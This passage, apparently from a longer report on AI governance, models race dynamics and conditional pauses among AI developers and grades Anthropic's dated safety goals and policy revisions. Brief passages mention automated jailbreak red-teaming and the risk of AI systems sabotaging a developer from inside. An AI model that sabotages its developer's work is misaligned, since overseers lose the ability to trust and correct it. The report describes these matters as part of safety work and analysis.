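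Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg described the general problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). When several well-meaning people can each take an action alone, it will happen too often, because only the most optimistic of them has to be convinced. One remedy is to require wider agreement. If three of the five developers had to estimate a positive margin before anyone could release a model, the chance of releasing the unsafe model would fall from 58% to 3%. The rule would hold back a model with a true margin of +1 only 3% of the time.

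These figures assume that the five errors are independent. Developers use similar tests, hire from the same pool of staff and read the same research, so they are likely to make some of the same mistakes. If the correlation between any two errors is 0.75, the highest estimate exceeds the truth by only 0.58, and the chance that someone releases the unsafe model falls to about a third. But shared errors make a vote less useful, since three developers who rely on the same faulty test add little to one another's judgement.

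An auditor can separate selection from bias by collecting estimates from every developer, including those that waited. If the average estimate is accurate, the first releaser was probably unlucky. If the average is too high as well, the developers share a bias. Without this check, a principal might impose a severe penalty on a developer whose forecasts are no worse than anyone else's.

A developer can also correct its own estimate. If it is ready to release and finds that four equally well-informed rivals with similar models seem to be holding back over safety, it should suspect that its tests have missed something. But the rivals may be holding back for other reasons, such as a shortage of computers.

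### Slowing down alone

The table shows what different kinds of restraint achieve in Gan's model. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses the best human experts in every field. Developers can use their computing power for research that makes AI more capable, safety research or serving customers.

| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
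|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% each | 18 months | 75% |
| One slows down alone | 0.06% for one, 35% for its rivals | Differs between developers | 57% |
| All follow a common rule that adds at most 12 months | 7.7% each | 30 months | 47% |
| All follow the rule that is best for them jointly | 0.06% each | 69 months | 6% |

If only one of the three developers almost stops its capability research, the reduction in risk is 27% of what it would be if all three did. A rule that sets a modest time limit for all three reduces risk more than one developer acting alone.

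The numbers are illustrative. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose *κ* so that racing developers would spend 50% of their computing power on capability research. When the model starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead, the best common rule lowers that chance to 3.8%. The model leaves out what customers and patients lose while they wait for better AI, losses that a government would have to count.

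Rivals might not slow down in response to one developer's restraint. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues think they should if the commitment is credible. In Gan's model with *N* developers, a small slowdown by one leads rivals to slow down too only if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times the value that each developer keeps whether it wins or loses. This is always true for two developers. For three, the prize must be more than three times that value, and for four, more than eight times. Below these levels, the rivals speed up.

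A developer can also reduce the incentive to race by promising to give away part of the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* models firms that pledge a large share of any extremely large profits to good causes. In the model, firms are more willing to join when the race is more dangerous, but rivals have to believe the promise. A smaller prize might help because, in Gan's results, cutting it by two-thirds would lead developers to use about 8% of their computing power on capability research instead of 50%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 49%.

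### Slowing down if rivals do

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when asked whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed but added that such a deal would be hard to enforce. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange and examines why enforcement is so hard.

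In this model, two firms develop a technology, and the risk of disaster depends on how far the more advanced firm has progressed. Each firm can stop for good and keep earning money from what it has built. Once the risk is high enough, each wants to stop if the other does. If they can observe each other perfectly, they do stop, although usually later than a single firm would. With one set of values from the paper, a single firm stops after 1.9 units of development time, while two competing firms can continue until about 3.5.

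Getting competing developers to stop is much harder when they are slow to notice that a rival has stopped. Suppose a developer that stops loses $10 million for every week its rival carries on, and gains $100 million once both have stopped. If the rival will stop as soon as it notices, stopping first pays only if the rival notices in less than ten weeks. If firms notice too slowly, both may keep racing until there is a disaster.

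Learning sooner that a rival has stopped also tempts developers to wait, since each loses little by letting the other stop first. Fudenberg and Koh find that, when detection is fast enough, this waiting prolongs development only by about the time it takes to notice the stop.

The outcome also depends on how much each firm trusts the other to be willing to stop. If each thinks the other is quite likely to be a type that never stops, both race until disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, they might either stop at once or never stop. When trust is high, two firms that are both willing to stop are very unlikely to race forever.

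A conditional commitment should therefore specify what counts as stopping, who checks it, and how soon rivals will hear about it. "We will pause large training runs within 14 days if our two closest rivals have verifiably paused theirs" is much more useful than "we would support a pause". The commitment should also specify when a pause ends. Fudenberg and Koh assume that stopping is permanent, but a developer can restart a training run, so its rivals need to be able to see a restart too.

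### The proposals of September 2026

According to the news agency ANI, in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026), Amodei proposed three steps in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*: outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic, which had earlier that year dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, committed to the first step on its own. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators.

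The first step began as a unilateral commitment and became reciprocal within days. It was probably the easiest to match, because hosting evaluators burdens a developer far less than slowing down. It could make the second step possible, though it doesn't limit anyone's speed itself. If a company allowed it, an evaluator inside could confirm to rivals within days that a training run had stopped. That would shorten the delay that makes stopping first so risky in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

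An agreement on pace needs enforcement if developers would gain by cheating. In Gan's model they would, because each can improve its odds by secretly speeding up. Gan also argues that the White House Accord wouldn't slow the race, since its audits cover safety and leave each company free to choose its speed. In the model, if all three developers raised the share of computing power they spend on safety from 5% to 25%, they would also put more into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 54%. With the same safety share and the best common rule on capability research, the chance would be about 4%.

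Competition law is another obstacle. An agreement between rivals to release products later can look like a cartel, and Gan notes that even the Accord's regular meetings might raise antitrust concerns. Developers would face less legal risk if they agreed only on research pace and safety standards, not on prices or output, and even less if a government set the rule.

### China, and the case against slowing down

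A common rule for American developers wouldn't bind Chinese ones. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes the best-known version of this objection, from former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. In 2024 he called hopes for an international safety treaty "fanciful". He argued that any agreement would be unstable, because governments that took AGI seriously enough to fear it would also see that falling a few months behind could leave them behind permanently.

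One argument for racing assumes that each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) replies that a country's decision to race can affect whether its opponent races. If racing makes the opponent more likely to race, the country has to count that against racing, along with the safety it gives up. The reply is weaker if the opponent has already decided to race regardless.

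*The IAEA Solution*, published by GovAI, describes a pact that might hold without outside enforcement. The country that is behind agrees not to pursue a dangerous kind of technology, and in return the leader shares other discoveries. When the reward for being ahead is high, the pact works only if the gap between the two countries is neither too wide nor too narrow.

The objection also depends on how long a commitment delays developers. Suppose American developers are six months ahead and agree to test every new model for 30 days before release. If they stopped all other work during testing, three releases would use up half their lead. If they continued to train the next model while they tested, each release would come a month later, but the delays wouldn't add up. A long pause in training is much harder to reconcile with a small lead.

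Others deny that the industry needs to slow down at all. In *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), the Indian news site ETV Bharat reported that Meta's chief executive had implied this and cited his company's delay of a model over safety and security concerns. If developers hold back unsafe models voluntarily, a common rule would mostly delay safe ones.

But delays like Meta's, or OpenAI's with GPT-6.1 Astra, prove little about dangers that a developer's own tests miss, or about a developer that believes it is about to lose the market. The selection effect is another reason for doubt, because even if four out of five developers hold back an unsafe model, the public is still exposed to the fifth developer's model.

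The case against slowing down is strongest if the danger is small. Gan reports that AI researchers' median survey estimates of the chance of catastrophe are 5–10%, while the model can't reproduce the assumed racing speed if that chance is below about 12% at full speed. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the model's figure is for a very fast takeoff. But someone who thinks that even a fast takeoff would carry a risk of only 5% has little reason to rely on Gan's estimates, and might prefer a short common test period to a rule that lengthens development by years.

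## Publishing, grading and revising dated safety goals

AI developers have no common binding rules on testing or pace, so outsiders rely largely on the goals each company sets for itself. If a company publishes a goal with a date, anyone can later ask whether it finished the work. The answers also build a record of how well the company forecasts, as long as it doesn't erase the goals it missed or changed.

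Anthropic has published an unusually detailed record of its dated safety goals. Since February 2026 it has kept a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals with target dates. Anthropic logs each change to the list (Anthropic, 2026), and *Previous goals* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the original wording of goals that the company has completed or substantially changed.

### Anthropic's first seven grades

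By 19 October 2026 Anthropic had completed or retired seven goals. All dates in the table are in 2026 unless it gives another year.

| Goal | Set | Target | Stated confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose and start one to three long-shot security projects | 19 February | 1 April | High | Met, according to an entry dated 2 April |
| Write an internal report on how long to keep customers' data | 19 February | 1 April | High | Met on 29 March |
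| Study what an extremely secure research environment would need | 2 April | 15 May, later 30 September | None given | "Broadly achieved", without work on physical security |
| Build a prototype that can trace outputs to a particular model | 2 April | 30 September | None given | Met by 30 September |
| Publish policy proposals for managing AI risks | 19 February | 1 July | None given | Declared met on 8 July |
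| Check training and behaviour against Claude's constitution | 19 February | 1 October | Moderate, with high confidence in some parts | Retired on 19 October, partly unmet |
| Build a red-teaming method that matches outside attackers | 19 February | 1 January 2027 | Moderate | Met on 6 October |

The red-teaming goal is the clearest success. Anthropic pays outsiders who find jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards), and it wanted an internal method at least as good as all of them combined. It tested an automated system on eight questions and three generations of its biological-weapons classifiers. The system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 combinations and took one or two days instead of weeks or months. Anthropic finished 87 days early. The original goal also covered chemical weapons, but the company has reported results only for biological ones. It plans to publish a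 fuller account.

Anthropic postponed the security study by 138 days, announcing the delay ten days before the study was due. It wanted to use the resources for a broader effort to fix many smaller weaknesses, which it thought would do more for safety. That may well be right, but the target for the broader effort stayed at July 2027, so outsiders can't tell whether the extra resources sped it up. The May version of the roadmap (Anthropic, 2026) also mistakenly gave 15 September as one of the deadlines, an error the company corrected in late July.

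Claude's constitution is a public document that describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave. The goal linked to the constitution combined several tasks, and Anthropic retired that goal 18 days after its target date. The company had kept the constitution up to date and had included interpretability methods, which examine a model's internal workings, in its assessments. But it had tested its own arguments about the models' alignment less extensively than it had intended.

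Anthropic had also stopped routinely checking samples of training data against the constitution, because the checks found nothing that existing reviews had missed. The checks may have been redundant or not sensitive enough. Anthropic could find out which by planting known violations in a sample and counting how many the checks catch.

A lenient grader could say that Anthropic met six of the seven goals, but a strict one who used the original dates and full wording might be sure of only two or three. Anthropic recorded the first goal as met one day after its target date and the policy goal a week after its own, but did not say whether the work itself was late.

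Five goals are still due. The three that date from February have kept their original targets, according to a list by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

| Goal | Set | Target | What Anthropic has to produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy proposal on outside evaluators who work inside AI companies | October 2026 | 15 December 2026 | A published proposal |
| Policy framework on the pace of AI development | October 2026 | 15 January 2027 | A proposal, or an explanation of why it decided against one |
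| Automated investigation of attempts to misuse its models | February 2026 | 1 January 2027 | A system that needs little or no human help |
| Close monitoring of its own AI development | February 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Central records of all critical work, which AI analyses for threats |
| Broad improvements in security | February 2026, widened in October | 1 July 2027 | A "strong majority" of the improvements on its list |

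It will be almost impossible for Anthropic to fail to meet its goal on the pace of development, because it can meet the goal by explaining why it published nothing. The security goal requires far more, and in October the company added work on data centres to it without extending the deadline.

### What seven grades can show

Anthropic writes its own safety goals, grades itself on them and chooses what to publish. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the company's Risk Reports to discuss changes to the roadmap and any missed goals. The roughly yearly outside review covers only procedure, so the reviewer wouldn't have to question a generous grade.

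Even with fair grades, seven goals are weak evidence of how well Anthropic forecasts. A forecaster is well calibrated if the things it calls 90% likely happen about 90% of the time. Anthropic was highly confident of meeting two of the goals in full, and it met both. But a company with only a 22% chance of meeting each goal would still meet both about one time in twenty. The two goals were also fairly easy, since Anthropic had six weeks to write a report and choose some projects, and the planning fallacy is weakest for short, simple tasks.

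The constitution goal is a little more informative because Anthropic stated separate confidence levels for different parts of it. Anthropic had moderate confidence in the parts of its alignment assessments that used interpretability, and high confidence in the rest. The interpretability work seems to have gone roughly as planned. The shortfall was in testing the company's arguments, which, on the most natural reading, was part of the high-confidence work. A single such reversal could easily be chance.

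Nobody outside Anthropic knows what probabilities "high" and "moderate" stand for. Suppose a company said it was 90% sure of meeting each of 20 goals. If it was well calibrated, it would have a 4% chance of meeting 15 or fewer, compared with 76% if its true chance was 70% per goal. Twenty goals would therefore usually be enough to detect an error of that size, but Anthropic would take nearly two years to accumulate that many at its present rate.

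Anthropic could make its record more useful by publishing the probability that it will meet each goal on time. Outsiders could then score these forecasts by squared error, as in the charge for wrong forecasts described earlier, even if no money changed hands. They should score the original version of each goal as well as the revised one. Otherwise, a company could look well calibrated by moving the dates it expected to miss.

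### From a pause pledge to public goals

The roadmap replaced part of a stricter system. Anthropic's earlier policy set the safeguards required at each level of AI capability, and the company pledged to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach a level before its safeguards were ready. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) calls the new roadmap goals "not hard commitments" and promises that the company will grade its progress openly.

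Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He counts the company's work on jailbreaks as a partial success for the old policy, because the policy made Anthropic's models harder to jailbreak than they would otherwise have been, at least for requests about chemical and biological weapons. Researchers developed new classifiers largely because of the policy. Other teams then had to build the classifiers into products, keep their running costs low, deal with complaints about wrongly blocked requests, and get partner companies to run them too. Many of these people had other priorities, but they cooperated because the goal was clear and the leadership supported it. Karnofsky is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

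The requirements for more advanced models had the opposite effect. Staff generally understood them to mean that Anthropic would have to protect its models from theft by state-backed attackers, perhaps within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do this without drastically slowing development. The urgency disappeared, and staff could only attempt projects that would probably fail, or improve security gradually and hope the requirements wouldn't apply soon.

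Karnofsky also felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the capabilities in question. If Anthropic had found that a model crossed one of these capability thresholds, its own policy would have required a pause. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable judgements.

On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the new policy took effect, Anthropic concluded that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Despite the pressure, the company disclosed the concern and published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work.

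Karnofsky concludes that a goal works best if it is ambitious but achievable, and clearly good for safety even if circumstances change. While writing the roadmap, Anthropic asked the people who would do the work whether it was possible. They could rule out impossible goals, although the planning fallacy may still have made them too optimistic about dates. Karnofsky expects embarrassment, annoyed executives and poor performance reviews to provide enough pressure, though he admits this is uncertain.

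Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic can change anything in the new policy whenever it likes, so the policy is a plan that commits the company to very little. The old safety levels were useful to outsiders because they forced the company either to keep its promises, even at great expense, or to admit that it hadn't. Now it only has to make what it considers a strong argument for safety. He also says that many people made important decisions based on the earlier promises. He thinks that if Anthropic can't trust itself to measure capabilities honestly when a pause is at stake, that is evidence that self-governance has failed.

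GovAI somewhat favours the change, though its initial reaction was rather negative. Its reviewers worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will weaken their own promises without publishing anything comparable. But they already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer honesty to a promise the company would break. They suggest adding firmer commitments, such as assigning a minimum number of staff to the roadmap's goals or requiring board approval before releasing very capable models.

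The jailbreak work is weaker evidence for the new system than it seems, because Anthropic did it while the pause pledge was in force. Karnofsky credits the publicly declared goal and the leadership's support, but a critic could credit the threat of a pause, and the two explanations are hard to separate. The roadmap is a better test because it carried no such threat. Anthropic met its red-teaming goal early, but it retired the constitution goal with some of the work undone and faced little consequence.

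Karnofsky's account of pressure on risk assessments seems more convincing, partly because it reflects badly on his own employer. It also fits the evidence on penalties. If admitting a problem has severe consequences and only the developer can see it, a larger penalty gives the developer more reason to overlook it. An outside assessor would reduce that pressure without removing the condition. Anthropic kept a few conditional promises to delay, for example if it has a significant lead over competitors, but it would usually judge for itself whether they applied.

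### A security standard narrowed just before it applied

The old policy was flexible too. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic changed a footnote in it about the security standard for ASL-3, the third of its safety levels, and described the change as a minor revision. It activated the standard later that month.

The earlier wording excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the people the standard had to protect against. The new wording excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working under a state's influence, so Anthropic no longer had to show that a technically skilled employee acting alone could not steal a model.

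In the change log of its version 3.0 policy, Anthropic said that such protection wasn't necessary for the risks in question. The main danger was that many people could get help with weapons from a model without safeguards. A universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to cause this, and few employees could steal a model. The other danger was that AI systems might sabotage the company from inside, which generally doesn't require stealing a model.

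This is a reasonable argument, but Anthropic could have made it months earlier. Karnofsky later said that staff had disagreed about whether the standard covered sophisticated employees with authorised access, and that he thought protecting against them would have been unrealistic in the time available. Both explanations can be true, since a company may lack both a good reason to do something and the time to do it. But an outsider who sees only the first can't tell how much the approaching date influenced the decision.

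If Anthropic couldn't put the required safeguards in place immediately, its policy at the time allowed temporary measures to reduce the risk to an acceptable level until they were ready. Anthropic could instead have kept the wider standard and published what was missing. That would probably have been more embarrassing, but it would have left the original requirement in place.

### Two other dated promises

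In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team that aimed to solve, within four years, the core technical problems of controlling AI much smarter than people. The 20% computing pledge mentioned earlier was for this work and covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned.

The four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI hasn't technically missed the date. Its intermediate goal was to build an automated researcher, roughly as capable as a human, to work on the problems. But it set no dates for this or for the steps towards it, and it didn't define a measurable test for whether the problems were solved. Anthropic's red-teaming goal was much easier to grade because Anthropic named a comparison in advance.

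The compute pledge had a similar problem. OpenAI could have used almost none of the promised computing power in the first three years and still claimed it would catch up in the fourth. The promised amount was also fixed, and if a company's total computing power triples every year, a fifth of what it had in 2023 is less than 1% of what it has three years later. Florida's allegation that the team received only 1–2% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which total the state used. A schedule of quarterly amounts would have shown within months whether OpenAI was keeping its promise.

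In the second promise, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI developers agreed to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more joined later. Each company had to explain in its framework how it would identify severe risks and what it would do if it couldn't keep them low enough.

| Result | Number of companies (approximate) |
|---|---|
| Published a framework by the Paris summit or very close to it | 11 |
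| Published a draft in time, but finished it late | 1 (xAI) |
| Published no comparable framework | 8 |

The exact numbers depend on what counts as a framework, but the total is consistent with that of GovAI, which found in early 2026 that 11 companies besides Anthropic had adopted one. Several companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, published theirs in the last ten days or so before the deadline, much as the US drug regulator's approvals bunch before its deadlines. Elon Musk's xAI said it would finish its draft within three months but took about six.

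A company could keep the Seoul promise by publishing a document, so outsiders could easily check whether it had met the deadline but learned little about whether its safeguards worked. The deadline still probably prompted some companies to publish, since about half of the frameworks appeared shortly before it. According to GovAI, such frameworks have also served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union.

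### Who may move a date?

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's main policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and record the differences. It sets no such approval procedure for the roadmap, but must report roadmap changes afterwards.

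Anthropic says it will "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious merely because the company can't achieve it. Whether it keeps this promise depends on its true reason for changing a goal, which outsiders can't observe. A team that is behind schedule can nearly always find other work that seems more valuable, and may sincerely believe that it is. An overconfident team has a further excuse, since it may expect to do the postponed work quickly later.

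A revised goal is an improvement if it removes at least as much risk as the old one, or if it removes slightly less but frees resources that demonstrably remove more risk elsewhere. If it leaves more risk in place without that gain, the company has lowered its goal. Readers often can't tell from the wording alone which change a company has made.

In version 3.0, for example, Anthropic's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons applied to models that could significantly help an expert-backed team make weapons far more destructive than the COVID-19 pandemic. In version 3.4, it applies to models that could replace a rare, world-leading specialist on such a team, for weapons whose consequences could be about as bad as the pandemic's or worse. The new version also covers less destructive weapons, but it seems to require more help from the model. Readers can't judge whether the standard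 is now stricter without knowing which models the two versions would classify differently.

Small changes in wording can also move a deadline. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified its promise to update the public constitution within 90 days. The 90 days used to start when the company made a relevant internal update, but now they start when it deploys a model trained on the new text. If training takes four months, the public could wait seven months instead of three. Anthropic may have always meant the later starting point, but it could have published an example of how the change affected the timing.

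A developer could use rules like these for its dated safety goals:

| Change | Who approves it | What the developer publishes |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier date or a more demanding goal | The team responsible | The new wording |
| A short postponement | An executive outside the team | The reason and the new date, before the old date passes |
| A long postponement or a less demanding goal | Someone outside the company | The extra risk, what will reduce it in the meantime, and the outside finding |
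| Retirement of a goal | Someone outside the company | A grade against the original wording |

The developer should also publish the beliefs that would have led it to keep the original goal. If it postpones a security study because another project is more urgent, it can name a result that the other project should achieve by the study's original date. Outsiders could then check whether the switch was worthwhile.

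### An escape clause with an outside check

A rule with no exceptions can force a developer to meet a date that no longer makes sense, while one the developer can change freely may have little effect. The economists Marina Halac and Pierre Yared studied this choice in *Commitment versus Flexibility with Costly Verification* (2020). In their model, an agent knows more than the principal about which action is best, but prefers to go further than it should. The principal can pay to verify what the agent knows.

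If verification is cheap enough, the best rule lets the agent do what it likes up to a limit. To go beyond the limit, the agent can ask for verification and receive whatever the evidence justifies. Halac and Yared call this a threshold with an escape clause.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a developer asks to postpone a safety goal. It needs no extra time in 50% of cases, one week in 20%, two weeks in 15%, six weeks in 10% and twelve weeks in 5%. It always wants two weeks more than it needs. Giving it too much or too little time costs $100,000 times the square of the error in weeks, and an accurate outside check costs $300,000. The last column shows a developer that wants five weeks more than it needs.

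| Rule | Average cost if it wants two extra weeks | Average cost if it wants five |
|---|---|---|
| The developer chooses any date | $400,000 | $2.5M |
| No postponement | $1.16M | $1.16M |
| Up to one week, and never more | $920,000 | $920,000 |
| Up to one week freely, and more after a check | $140,000 | $140,000 |
| A check for every postponement | $150,000 | $150,000 |

The first two rows show what Karnofsky and his critics disagree about. A developer whose judgement is only slightly biased does better with full freedom than with a rigid date, but the rigid date is better once the developer would take more than about 3.4 unnecessary weeks. An escape clause with a check works well in both cases, so the principal doesn't have to know how biased the developer is.

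Anthropic's old policy also had an escape clause, but without the outside check. According to GovAI, the 2023 version let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would have judged for itself whether this condition was met, when it had a strong commercial reason to decide that it was.

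Halac and Yared's result depends on conditions that may not hold for AI developers. If checks are expensive, the principal may do better to verify only medium-sized requests. The model also assumes that the agent knows how much time it needs. An overconfident developer may believe it can still catch up, and so may not ask for an extension until it is too close to the deadline for a proper check. It should therefore have to ask as soon as it misses a milestone, even if it still expects to finish on time.

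The check also needs a competent reviewer. Anthropic says no well-established organisations yet review Risk Reports like its own, and probably none review requests to move a safety goal either. The outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to host could do this work if the companies gave them the original plan, the staffing records and the results so far. The evaluators would also need the right to publish a refusal in order to judge a request fairly.
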